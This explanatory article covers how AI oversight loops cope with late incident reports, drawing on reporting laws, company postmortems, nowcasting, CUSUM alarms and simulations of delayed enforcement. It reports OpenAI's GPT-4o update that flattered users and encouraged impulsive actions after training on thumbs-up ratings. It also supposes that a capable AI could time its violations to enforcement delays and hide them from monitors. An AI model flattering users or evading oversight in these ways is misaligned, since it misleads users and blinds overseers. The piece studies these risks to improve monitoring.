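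The amendment also sends some reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This generally applies when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The change may speed up cases that affect many countries. However, a national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the Act has to ask the AI Office to assess it, and the office can take up to four months to decide whether to use its powers.

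The rule-makers have also been late. Article 73 required the European Commission to publish guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not release a draft until 26 September, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page.

### Which governments require reports

The EU, California and New York have laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues write that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required such reports.

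That seems slightly too strong. Wei and Heim had already counted China in July 2025, because a 2023 regulation there requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government. This differs from a duty to report injuries, which may be why China is missing from the later count. California's collision reports are another borderline case, since they concern AI systems but come from a traffic regulator.

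The wider point of Mengesha and colleagues holds either way. Most of the world's AI systems fall under no reporting mandate. The EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and the two state laws don't require individual reports to be made public. Outside overseers will therefore still depend largely on the news and on what companies choose to publish.

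### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Some companies have published timelines of their own corrections. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, with less than two between the first mitigation and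 the end of the rollback.

The first warning came before the release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

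The trial was very unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and people like flattery. The update's training had the same weakness, since it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. More trial data would have made the estimate of users' approval more precise without revealing the problem. The testers' complaint was vague, but it measured something more relevant than users' approval.

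### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a slower correction. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults made some of its Claude models give worse answers. The faults affected quality rather than safety, but the correction went through the same stages.

| Fault | Began | Correction | Time to correction |
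|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September | 30 days |
| A misconfiguration sometimes inserted wrong characters or words into answers | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug made some models choose the wrong next word | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |

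At first the routing fault affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

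Several things made the early signals easy to discount. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem. Because three faults were active at once, the symptoms differed between models and hardware, and the complaints looked like random degradation with no common cause.

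Anthropic took most of the 30 days to recognise that the routing fault was a problem. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and deployed the fix soon afterwards. A test sensitive enough to detect the fault in early August could have saved weeks, whereas faster engineering would have saved days at most. OpenAI's problem was quicker to spot because its update reached all users within two days and changed the model's tone in almost any conversation.

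Both accounts come from the companies and concern faults that ordinary users could see. In most of these cases, the engineers could return to an earlier version they knew worked. A rare harm, or one that victims don't associate with AI, would probably take longer to notice. If a fault had been in the model from the start, engineers would have no good version to restore.

Anthropic began deploying the fix for the routing fault on 4 September but didn't finish on its own platform until 16 September, so some users could still encounter the fault for up to 12 days after the rollout began. Anyone judging the fix by complaints in that period might have thought it too weak and added another correction, as the chatbot staff did with their filters.

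## Estimating current harm and raising alarms from incomplete reports

Late reports make the present look safer than it is, because the newest weeks are missing the most reports. Suppose 50 incidents happen every week. The overseer learns of 40 percent of them in the same week, 70 percent by the end of the next week, 90 percent a week later and all of them a week after that. The counts for the latest four weeks are then 50, 45, 35 and 20. A chart of these counts shows harm falling by more than half even though the true rate is constant, and it will show the same fall next week.

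This false decline could lead the overseer to relax restrictions. If the limit is 50 incidents a week, the newest figure makes harm look 30 incidents below it. An overseer who used integral control on that figure alone would keep loosening restrictions until the figure reached 50. Because the figure includes only 40 percent of incidents, 125 would then be happening every week.

Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, found the same pattern in a database of armed conflict with weekly releases. On 30 June 2024, the database listed 445 events in Africa for the week that began on 17 June. By late December, it listed 870 for that week.

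### Dividing by the share reported so far

The simplest correction is to divide each count by the share of its reports expected to have arrived so far. In the example, 20/0.4, 35/0.7 and 45/0.9 all give 50.

The estimate for the newest week is the least certain because each report in it stands for two and a half incidents. If N incidents happened and each had a chance p of being in the data by now, the variance of the estimate is

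N(1 − p)/p

*Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* (Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues) gives this formula for disease reports. With N = 50, the typical error is about 9 incidents for the newest week, 5 for the week before and 2 for the week before that. An overseer who sees an estimate of 58 for the newest week therefore has little reason to think harm has risen.

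The correction works badly when incidents are rare. If five happen in a week, there is an 8 percent chance that none is reported that week. The corrected estimate is then also zero, because the correction only divides the reported count by the share reported so far.

Different kinds of incident may also need different estimates of the share reported so far. Razakason and colleagues found that events with more deaths entered the database sooner, while events in countries with more restrictive governments and media tended to enter later. If severe AI incidents also reach the overseer sooner, using one share for all incidents will overestimate recent severe harm and underestimate recent mild harm.

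### Filling in the missing reports

Public-health agencies have dealt with delayed reports for decades. They use *nowcasting*, which means estimating how many events have already happened from the reports received so far. It starts with a table that sorts reports by when the event happened and how long the report took to arrive.

| Week of incident | Reported the same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Known now |
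|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 10 | ? | 45 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | ? | ? | 35 |
| 4 | 20 | ? | ? | ? | 20 |

The known cells form a triangle, and the nowcast estimates the rest. Overton, Abbott and colleagues did this each week during an outbreak of more than 3,000 cases (*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, 2023). In their model, the expected number in each cell is the number of cases on the cell's day multiplied by the probability of the cell's delay. They assumed that both change smoothly, allowed for weekly cycles, and published a range in which the final count should fall.

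Delays estimated from all the reports received so far are too short, because recent incidents appear in the table only if they were reported quickly. The average delay in the table is 0.67 weeks, but the true average is one week. Similarly, 53 percent of the reports received so far arrived in the week of the incident, instead of the true 40 percent. An overseer who divided the newest count by 0.53 would get 37.5 and still see a decline. To avoid this, the overseer can estimate delays only from weeks old enough for all their reports to have arrived, or use a statistical method that accounts for the missing long delays.

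Estimating delays also requires a record of when each report first appeared. Razakason and colleagues had to download the conflict database every Sunday for almost a year, because an entry's timestamp changes whenever someone edits it. Overton and colleagues had no daily copies of their data and later found that dates of first symptoms arrived about two days later than the records implied. A company can avoid this problem with very little effort by saving a dated copy of its incident log each week.

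*Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak* used the same approach to estimate unreported hospital cases in Germany's 2011 E. coli outbreak, and *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applied it to an insurance-modelling company's data on cyber incidents.

### When reporting slows down or speeds up

A nowcast relies on reports continuing to arrive as they did in the past. Suppose the true total stays at 50, but staff shortages reduce the share reported in the first week from 40 to 30 percent. The newest count falls to 15, and dividing by 0.4 gives 37.5, which wrongly shows a decline of a quarter. If news coverage instead raises the share to 60 percent, the count rises to 30 and the estimate to 75.

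A week later, the overseer can begin to distinguish faster reporting from a real rise. Roughly 22 more reports about that week should arrive if 75 incidents happened, but only about 10 if people merely reported sooner, assuming the remaining reports keep their usual spacing. Publicity that prompts people to report incidents they would otherwise never have reported is harder to detect, since the delays may look normal.

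The English mpox data had all these problems. Early in the outbreak, cases seemed to grow by about 30 percent a day. Overton and colleagues think a burst of reports as awareness spread probably inflated this figure. Health teams at first recorded the date of first symptoms for more than 90 percent of cases, but the share fell to about 50 percent after the questionnaires became optional. Nowcasts based on symptom dates were first too high and then too low.

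Overton and colleagues adjusted for some changes by editing the old data. When laboratories added a day of processing, the researchers added a day to earlier delays so that the model would learn the current pattern. For test dates, the adjusted model did slightly better on all three of their measures. For symptom dates, a similar adjustment reduced the bias but worsened the score that combines the width and accuracy of the predicted range. They could make these corrections only because they worked closely with the people who processed the data. An outsider who relies on a company's published incident counts wouldn't know that its review team had changed its working hours.

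### Nowcasting AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues propose treating AI incidents similarly. Their model uses incident reports, a measure of how widely people use the system, a model of reporting delays, and an index of public attention based on Google searches. It first corrects the incident counts for late reports, then adjusts for use and public attention where the data permit. They model the delays with a log-normal distribution, which allows for many short delays and a few very long ones.

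The result places each kind of incident in one of six phases. In the first, there are no recorded cases, and in the second, cases are rare. In the third, incidents increase faster than use of the system. In the fourth, they settle at a high level without effective countermeasures. In the fifth, countermeasures have begun to contain them, and in the sixth, countermeasures have made them rare. Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits.

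For self-driving cars, the phases based on news reports matched those based on California's mandatory collision reports in only 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Late news was probably not the main reason for the mismatch, as the earlier comparison of the two series suggested, so better nowcasting wouldn't fix most of it.

Abraham and colleagues therefore want experts to decide the phase, with the model as one source of evidence. They show that a reader of the incident reports can identify when Cruise expanded its robotaxi service in California and when it stopped. This is a weak test of expert judgement because they had already analysed the state's records.

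The delay correction also has problems. For self-driving cars, it covers the latest six months, which should capture 95 percent of reports, but according to the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted, about 18 percent take longer than that. For deepfakes, they multiply the newest month's count by up to five. A factor of five implies that only a fifth of the incidents are known, which is hard to reconcile with a median delay of one day. Their delay curve also stays fixed over time, and they leave changing delays to future work.

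Small counts also make the phases unstable. The news-based data contain at most four self-driving incidents a month, and any month with one more incident than two months earlier can count as rapid expansion. The model put self-driving cars in that phase based on the final month, for which the corrected count was four. For deepfakes, the turning point stayed at March 2022 under many different settings, but the period since then is "mitigated" in one version of the classification and "unmitigated" in another.

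A companion paper by Mengesha and colleagues uses fewer categories. Analysts compare two periods to see whether more people are exposed to a harm and whether each exposure has become more dangerous. If experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, analysts do not classify the harm, which is a sensible precaution when data are sparse. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because it applies when exposure grows and the harm per exposure falls. The conversations about self-harm described earlier would fit that label, even though more of them went badly.

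### Which model version caused the harm

An oversight loop also has to match each report to the version of the system it concerns. Suppose a company replaces a chatbot that causes 50 incidents a week with one that causes 30. With the delays from the earlier example, the first week brings in 12 reports about the new model and 30 about the old one. A manager who counts reports by the week they arrive sees 42 in the first week, 36 in the second, 32 in the third and 30 in the fourth. After the first week, the manager might conclude that the new model had reduced incidents by 8 a week instead of 20, and tighten its filters in response to harm that the old model had caused.

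The date of an incident shows which version was involved only if the company switches everyone at once. Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If the new version handles 10 percent of conversations and causes 8 incidents in a week, while the old one handles 90 percent and causes 42, the new one causes harm about 1.7 times as often per conversation, which can't be seen from the total of 50. Each report therefore needs to include the version and filter settings that produced the answer, and the company needs to know how many conversations each version handled.

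Overseers should date a harm to when the AI system gave the answer or took the action. Someone might follow bad medical advice for months before becoming ill, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice. Overseers should also be careful using the old version's reporting delays to nowcast harm from the new one. A major release attracts attention, and if users report its faults sooner than usual, correcting for the old delays will make the new version look worse than it is.

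Virus researchers also revise their names for variants as they learn more. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) evaluates each nowcast using the variant labels that existed on the day it was made. A company could do the same if it discovered that it had recorded two model versions as one. It would correct its estimates of harm with the new labels, but judge its past decisions by the labels available at the time.

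### Adding up small excesses

Even with good estimates of recent harm, an overseer has to decide when a rise is real. Suppose a chatbot normally causes 10 incidents a week and the rate rises to 15. The weekly count typically varies by about 3 even at a constant rate, so a single week with 13 or 14 incidents is weak evidence of a rise, but several such weeks in a row are much stronger evidence.

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence. Each week, the overseer updates a total C:

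C ← max(0, C + incidents this week − r)

An alarm goes off when C exceeds a chosen threshold. The reference value r lies between the normal rate and the rate the overseer wants to detect. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice, which here is

r = (15 − 10) / ln(15/10) ≈ 12.3

At the normal rate, C falls by 2.3 a week on average and so stays near zero. When the rate rises to 15, C climbs by 2.7 a week on average and reaches a threshold of 10 in roughly four weeks. For example, if the weekly counts were 14, 17, 12 and 18, C would be 1.7, 6.3, 6.0 and 11.7, and the alarm would go off in the fourth week.

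The formula has the same form as the update for the safety penalty, with r in place of the limit, but here the running total triggers an investigation rather than directly setting the strength of a correction.

A simpler rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single week reaches 20. At the normal rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 290 weeks, close to CUSUM's rate with a threshold of 10. But it takes eight weeks on average to detect the rise to 15, while CUSUM takes about four and a half.

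CUSUM is less useful for rises smaller than the one it was designed for. If the rate goes up to 12, C still tends to fall, and the alarm takes about five months on average.

### False alarms and slow alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms less frequent but delays real ones. The table gives approximate averages for the example, assuming C starts at zero and every report arrives immediately.

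| Threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise from 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 2,400 | 6.4 |

Raising the threshold by 5 adds about two weeks to detection and makes false alarms roughly eight times rarer. This favours a fairly high threshold unless two extra weeks of harm would be very damaging. A company that monitors many kinds of harm needs an even higher threshold. With 50 separate totals and a threshold of 10 for each, it would get a false alarm about every six weeks.

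The overseer can also set several thresholds, each with a different response. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests a yellow alert for extra attention, an orange one for an investigation and a red one for immediate action, with false alarms every 20, 50 and 100 observations on average, respectively. With weekly data, even the red alert would give a false alarm about once every two years. This may be acceptable if the immediate action is easy to reverse, such as a temporary filter.

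These figures assume that the overseer knows the normal rate exactly. If the company estimates it as 10 from 20 weeks of data when it is really 11, false alarms would be about five times as frequent, or one every 15 months. Errors of this size are common with so little data. Heidema and colleagues simulated alarm rules based on estimated rates, and in 40 to 60 percent of cases false alarms came more often than intended. They cite a recommendation to use at least 200 observations, and show that even 200 isn't enough when incidents are rare.

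Collecting 200 observations from weekly AI data would take almost four years, and each new model version may have a different normal rate, so the company can't wait for an exact baseline. Heidema and colleagues propose raising the threshold enough to keep false alarms within the intended rate with high probability. A higher threshold slows detection, so they use outside knowledge of plausible rates to limit the delay. In a test on chikungunya infections among travellers from 2017 to 2023, the version that used such knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A company could similarly use results from a limited release to set a range for a new model's normal rate.

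### Alarms from late reports

Late reports delay every alarm. The most cautious approach is to wait until each week's count is complete. With the delays from the first example, waiting adds three weeks, so an alarm with a threshold of 10 takes about seven and a half weeks to detect the rise from 10 to 15. The chatbot would cause about 37 extra incidents before anyone began to correct it.

Counting reports by the week they arrive is faster. After the rise, the weekly number of reports goes from 10 to 12, then 13.5, 14.5 and 15. The reporting delay averages one week but postpones the alarm by almost two, because C loses five reports during the first three weeks and makes them up at only 2.7 a week. Counting by arrival also mixes model versions, and a batch of old reports arriving together can look like an outbreak.

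The worst approach is to feed the newest incomplete count into the rule and never update it. At 15 incidents a week, the overseer would enter about 6, far below the reference value of 12.3, and C would almost always stay at zero. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence from multiple data* notes the same danger in public health, where late reporting can keep counts below the threshold until most reports have arrived, so an alarm comes late or not at all.

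Dividing the newest count by 0.4 corrects the average but adds noise. At the normal rate of 10 incidents, it raises the typical error from about 3 to 5, so a threshold chosen for complete data would produce more false alarms.

Noufaily and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reports received so far with the number expected by now if nothing had changed. They sum this comparison over the newest week and a few earlier ones. In one of their calculations, the normal rate is 10 cases a week, an outbreak doubles it, and laboratories report only 15 percent of cases in the first week. Using the newest week alone gives a 22 percent chance of detecting the outbreak in its first week. Using three weeks of data raises the chance to 96 percent by the third week, with detection coming on average 1.4 weeks after the outbreak's first week. Part of that improvement comes from having three weeks instead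 of one in which to raise the alarm.

In a further test on British data for 12 organisms over 52 weeks, the method used only the reports available at the time. It raised as many weekly alarms (27) as the standard method did with complete data, though partly in different weeks. The new method was worse at detecting one-week spikes and better at detecting long periods of moderately high counts. Missing a one-week spike may matter little to an overseer whose corrections take weeks, since the spike will be over before any correction takes effect, but it would matter a great deal if a single week of harm could be catastrophic.

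Changes in reporting speed can still cause false alarms. In simulations by Noufaily and colleagues with 100 cases a week, the false alarm rate rose from 0.5 to 1.8 percent a week when reporting was gradually speeding up, and fell to 0.1 percent when it was slowing down. They found no clear effect with 10 cases a week or fewer. A large AI company with thousands of reports a week would probably be more sensitive to these changes, so it should check whether reports are arriving sooner before it treats an alarm as evidence of more harm.

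## How agents adapt to late enforcement

Users try to get past a chatbot's filters more often when enforcement seems lax, and give up when too many attempts fail. If enforcement runs late, they are responding to a level of strictness that suited an earlier week, and their response then affects the harm measurements used to set later enforcement.

### Rule-breaking when punishment lags

Itkin's model of late punishment, mentioned earlier as an example of a limit cycle, describes a population in which a share x of agents breaks the rules. Breaking them earns an agent an extra a, but the authority may impose a cost C. The probability of punishment, p, depends on how common rule-breaking was a time τ ago:

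x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − τ))]

The bracket is the average gain from breaking the rules once punishment is taken off. When it is positive, rule-breaking spreads, and when it is negative, rule-breaking declines. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change fastest in a mixed population. The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve around a threshold x_c:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − x_c)))

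Here s is the sharpness of the response. Punishment rises gradually when s is low, but when s is high, the authority tolerates almost everything below the threshold and punishes almost everything above it.

The population is in balance when p = a/C, because the expected punishment then cancels the gain. Near that balance, the model reduces to the familiar delayed loop, with gain

k = s a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)

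where x* is the share of rule-breakers at balance. As before, swings grow once kτ exceeds π/2, so the critical delay is π/(2k). A sharper response lowers it because a small rise in rule-breaking then produces a large rise in punishment.

In Itkin's example, a is 2, C is 7, s is 10 and the threshold is 72 percent. About 63 percent of agents break the rules at equilibrium, and the loop tolerates a delay of 0.47 time units. Doubling the sharpness reduces the tolerable delay to 0.25. Doubling the punishment instead lowers the share of rule-breakers to 54 percent, but also reduces the tolerable delay to 0.37.

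The authority in this model sets the punishment from the latest count it has, without keeping a running total. This method kept the chatbot's loop stable at any delay as long as K was below 1. Here the loop can still swing, because each spell of lax enforcement adds new rule-breakers to the existing ones, and they take time to change back.

### Three kinds of agent

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities for 500 steps. At each step, an agent could obey, break the rules moderately or break them radically. Bolder choices earned more but brought larger losses if the authority punished them. The authority's alarm was the average level of rule-breaking some steps earlier, with more weight on more visible agents.

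The simulations compared three kinds of agent:

- Fixed agents chose at random, with the same odds throughout.
- Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule based on the current (late) alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and any punishment they had just received. They had no memory.
- Learning agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action tends to pay off in each situation.

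A run counted as "runaway" if the share of radical agents rose above 40 percent at any point in its second half. The average share over the second half never exceeded 30 percent in these runs, so "runaway" does not mean unlimited growth here. The table gives the percentage of runaway runs among the 50 runs for each combination.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
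|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Fixed agents never showed runaway behavior, but only because punishment doesn't affect them, which also means that no amount of enforcement would improve their behavior.

Runs with reactive agents were always stable without a delay, and 90 percent were stable with a delay of two steps. With a delay of three steps, 62 percent ran away. Reactive agents break the rules as soon as the alarm falls, and they tend to do so together because they all see the same alarm. By the time the authority responds, rule-breaking is widespread.

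Learning agents coped better with delay than reactive agents, but even without delay only about 42 percent of their runs were stable. Most of the others oscillated without crossing the 40 percent threshold. Itkin attributes this instability to exploration, since the agents try a random action 8 percent of the time. He suggests they tolerate delay better because a learner's table retains past punishments, so the agent doesn't react to every period without punishment. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only one reactive rule, which differed from Q-learning in more than its lack of memory.

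In a separate test with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16 percent at sharpness s = 3 to 64 percent at s = 40. The largest increase was between s = 7 (28 percent) and s = 10 (52 percent). This agrees with the theory, although the theory predicts a single threshold and the observed change was more gradual.

The exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on where the line is set. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, the runaway rate is 100 percent with the line at 30 percent and 64 percent with it at 50 percent. The three kinds of agent keep the same order in both cases. The steps don't correspond to days or weeks.

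More importantly, these agents are very simple. They can't plan, communicate or coordinate, as Itkin acknowledges, and they also can't make themselves less visible. A capable AI system might learn how long enforcement takes and time its violations accordingly, in which case learning could make matters worse. It might also hide its violations, like the undetected misbehaviour in EleutherAI's model, so that measured harm fell while actual harm did not.

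### A regulator that learns too

Itkin also tried letting the authority learn, using a Q-learning regulator that chose how forcefully to punish at each step. The regulator's reward was higher when fewer agents were radical and when it used less force. With learning agents and a delay of six steps, runaway runs fell from 16 out of 50 to 10, while oscillating runs rose from 16 to 20 and stable runs from 18 to 20.

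Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the regulator mostly turned large swings into smaller ones, which may be the best an overseer with late information can do. The software also updated the regulator's estimates using the current alarm figure, which a real overseer wouldn't have yet.

### Classifier errors and hidden groups

Late information may also be wrong. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) extends the model to agents who post harmless, productive or dangerous content and an authority that sees only a classifier's labels. The experiment combined seven delays with four patterns of classifier error. The share of runaway runs rose from 6 percent at delays of up to four steps to 16 percent at six and 30 percent at eight, and at each delay it was nearly the same for every error pattern. Frequent false alarms, however, roughly doubled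 a "governance loss" at every delay. This measure combines missed danger, wrongly punished content and the cost of enforcement.

Itkin concludes that delay and classification errors are separate problems, and that fixing one won't fix the other. The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The alarm measures what agents actually do, so it doesn't include the classifier's errors, which can affect only how strongly the authority punishes particular agents. The chatbot's harm signal, in contrast, comes from the graders. If they missed half of all harmful answers, a rise in harm would appear half as large, which would halve the loop's gain.

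The same paper shows that an average can hide failures affecting an important group, the "bridge" users, who are the 12 percent of accounts that best connect otherwise separate communities. With the worst classifier, false alarms affected about 23 percent of bridge users at any time, compared with none under perfect classification. Yet the average usefulness of the population's activity stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 under all four error patterns, and the share of users punished didn't reveal the problem either.

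Overall error rates did reveal the problem, however, so the lesson applies to averages of outcomes, not to all averages. Itkin also calculates usefulness from what agents actually post, so wrongly punishing a productive post barely lowers measured usefulness. The classifier's settings imply a false-alarm rate of about 23 percent for the whole population, so the errors weren't concentrated on bridge users. Bridge users stand out only because the governance loss counts no one else's errors.

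The influence of bridge users seems to come more from their number of connections than from their position between communities. In a version of the model where dangerous content spreads from neighbour to neighbour, starting it among bridge users raised its peak from 37 to 56 percent of the population. Starting it among equally well-connected users who weren't bridges had almost the same effect.

An average can hide a large rise in harm to a small group. Suppose teenagers receive 5 percent of the chatbot's answers, and a new trick raises their harm rate from 20 to 80 per 100,000. The overall rate rises only to 23, well within the usual weekly error of about 6. Even if staff notice the rise, a general tightening that cuts every group's rate in proportion would bring the average back to 20 but leave teenagers at about 70. The loop would then stop correcting because the average had met its limit.

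### Delays on real platforms

Social media companies have enforced rules against adapting users for years. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a public EU database to measure how long content had been online before platforms removed it as illegal in 2024. The estimated average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These estimates are optimistic because the fitted curve gives little weight to the longest delays. Platforms report that they typically act within 24 hours of a notice, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone flags the content.

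In a simulated network of about 10,000 users, removal that took less than nine hours on average cut the amount of illegal content in circulation by at least 95 percent. When removal took a day on average, the number of users who saw illegal content fell by only about 60 percent. When removal took more than about 46 days, it made no noticeable difference to the amount in circulation.

The simulated users post illegal content at the same rate whatever the platform does, much like Itkin's fixed agents. Delay still causes a lot of harm because content spreads before the platform removes it. Truong and colleagues point out that real users often change what they post in response to moderation, and may post less illegal content when moderation is faster or stricter. If so, the simulation understates the value of fast moderation. It also can't show whether late moderation causes swings, because the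 simulated platform never tightens or relaxes its rules.

### Overseers who forget their own corrections

People on the other side of the loop also have trouble with delay. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied players of the Beer Distribution Game, in which four people run a supply chain from retailer to factory. Each orders beer from the next stage up and receives it weeks later. Spare stock costs money, and unfilled orders cost twice as much. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there.

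Stocks and orders nevertheless rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because the records of the others contained errors. The games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to have such errors, so typical players may have done worse.

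The players' main mistake was that they forgot orders they had already placed. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each of the 44 players and found that, on average, they took into account only 34 percent of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Only five counted more than two thirds of it. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived.

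For the chatbot's staff, the equivalent of beer on order is a filter change whose effect hasn't yet reached their data. Suppose they subtract a fraction β of the expected effect of such changes from the measured excess. If they predict those effects correctly, the loop becomes

h(n+1) = h(n) − K [β h(n) + (1 − β) h(n−d)]

Staff then act partly on the current harm rate and partly on the old one. With measurements two weeks old, counting none of the corrections that the measurements don't yet show (β = 0) gives the earlier stability limit of K = 0.618. Counting 34 percent of them, as the average player does, raises the limit to about 1.1, and counting all of them raises it to 2, the limit with no delay. Counting some of them therefore helps, but staff who correct forcefully need to count nearly all of them.

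Players also misunderstood what caused the swings. When Sterman asked them after the game to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising and then falling, and many blamed the customers for their own poor results. Chatbot staff would make the same mistake if they blamed returning attackers for a swing the staff had caused themselves, and better forecasts of attacks would do little to help them.

Time pressure and missing information don't fully explain these errors. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), each player set investment in a simulated economy where new equipment arrived after a construction delay. Players had complete information, no time limit and no opponents, but still produced large cycles. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that swings in the beer game persist even when every player knows how customer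 demand varies.

Practice seems to help. Fu and Gonzalez found that people's performance in the beer game improved significantly with repetition, contrary to the view that people can't learn to manage such systems. But players can finish a game in an hour and a half, while an oversight team may wait months to see one full swing, and by then the company may have released a new model.

Handing the job to a language model may not solve the problem. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) had four models play a version of the game in which a typhoon might close the import port. They compared the models with a rule that orders extra stock equal to the expected shortage. The models' extra orders were about 0.9 times the rule's for GPT-6.1 Terra, 1.8 times for GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.4 times for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3 times for Claude Opus 5.5.

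Most of the extra orders followed the first warning, when the chance of closure was 50 percent, and the models couldn't cancel them. When a later forecast showed the storm turning away, the rule cut its orders below normal, but the three models that had overreacted still ordered more than usual. On average, the warnings raised costs for all four models, though the increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models. Joo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language-model agents, like people, failed to fully account for orders they had placed but not yet received.

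The experiment used only ten patterns of customer demand. It also ran the models at low reasoning effort, and more careful reasoning might reduce the overreaction. Stock orders also differ from safety restrictions in many ways. Still, before letting a model adjust its safety filters, a company should test whether the model accounts for its earlier adjustments.

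## Designing an oversight loop that tolerates delay

The simplest way to make a loop tolerate late data is to make each correction smaller. Under the chatbot's weekly rule, with measurements d = 2 weeks old, a gain of K = 0.5 sent the harm rate well below its limit. Any gain up to about 0.148 brings the rate back to the limit without overshoot.

### Smaller corrections and longer waits

Weaker corrections let more harm through. If a new trick adds 10 to the harm rate, the corrections must eventually add up to 10. Each correction is K times a measured excess, so the weekly excesses must add up to 10/K. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a week, that is 20 extra harmful answers with K = 0.5 and 67 with K = 0.15, counting weeks below the limit as negative. The delay doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits how large K can be.

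A modest reduction in gain may achieve little if the loop is far past its stability limit. In Itkin's simulations with learning agents, halving the sharpness of the authority's response from 20 to 10 changed the share of runaway runs from 56 to 50 percent at a delay of 14 steps and from 62 to 66 percent at a delay of 20. Both differences could easily be chance. Runaway runs became much less common only when the sharpness fell below 10.

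Staff can also make one larger correction and wait until it shows in the data before making the next. A filter that goes live in week 0 affects that week's count, but that count can't influence the filters until week 3. If staff change the filters only every three weeks, each change removes a fraction K of the current excess, so the loop doesn't overshoot for any K up to 1.

The drawback is that staff ignore some of their data. With a three-week interval, only one weekly count both reflects the current filters and arrives in time for the next change. To average m such counts, staff need an interval of d + m weeks. Harm that starts just after the useful week also goes uncorrected for longer, up to five weeks.

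This rule fails if the wait is too short. Anthropic's routing fix, for example, took 12 days to reach everyone on the company's own platform. If each filter change takes an unnoticed extra week to reach users, every review relies on a count from before the last change. The harm rate would then swing indefinitely with K = 1, though the swings would still die out with K = 0.5.

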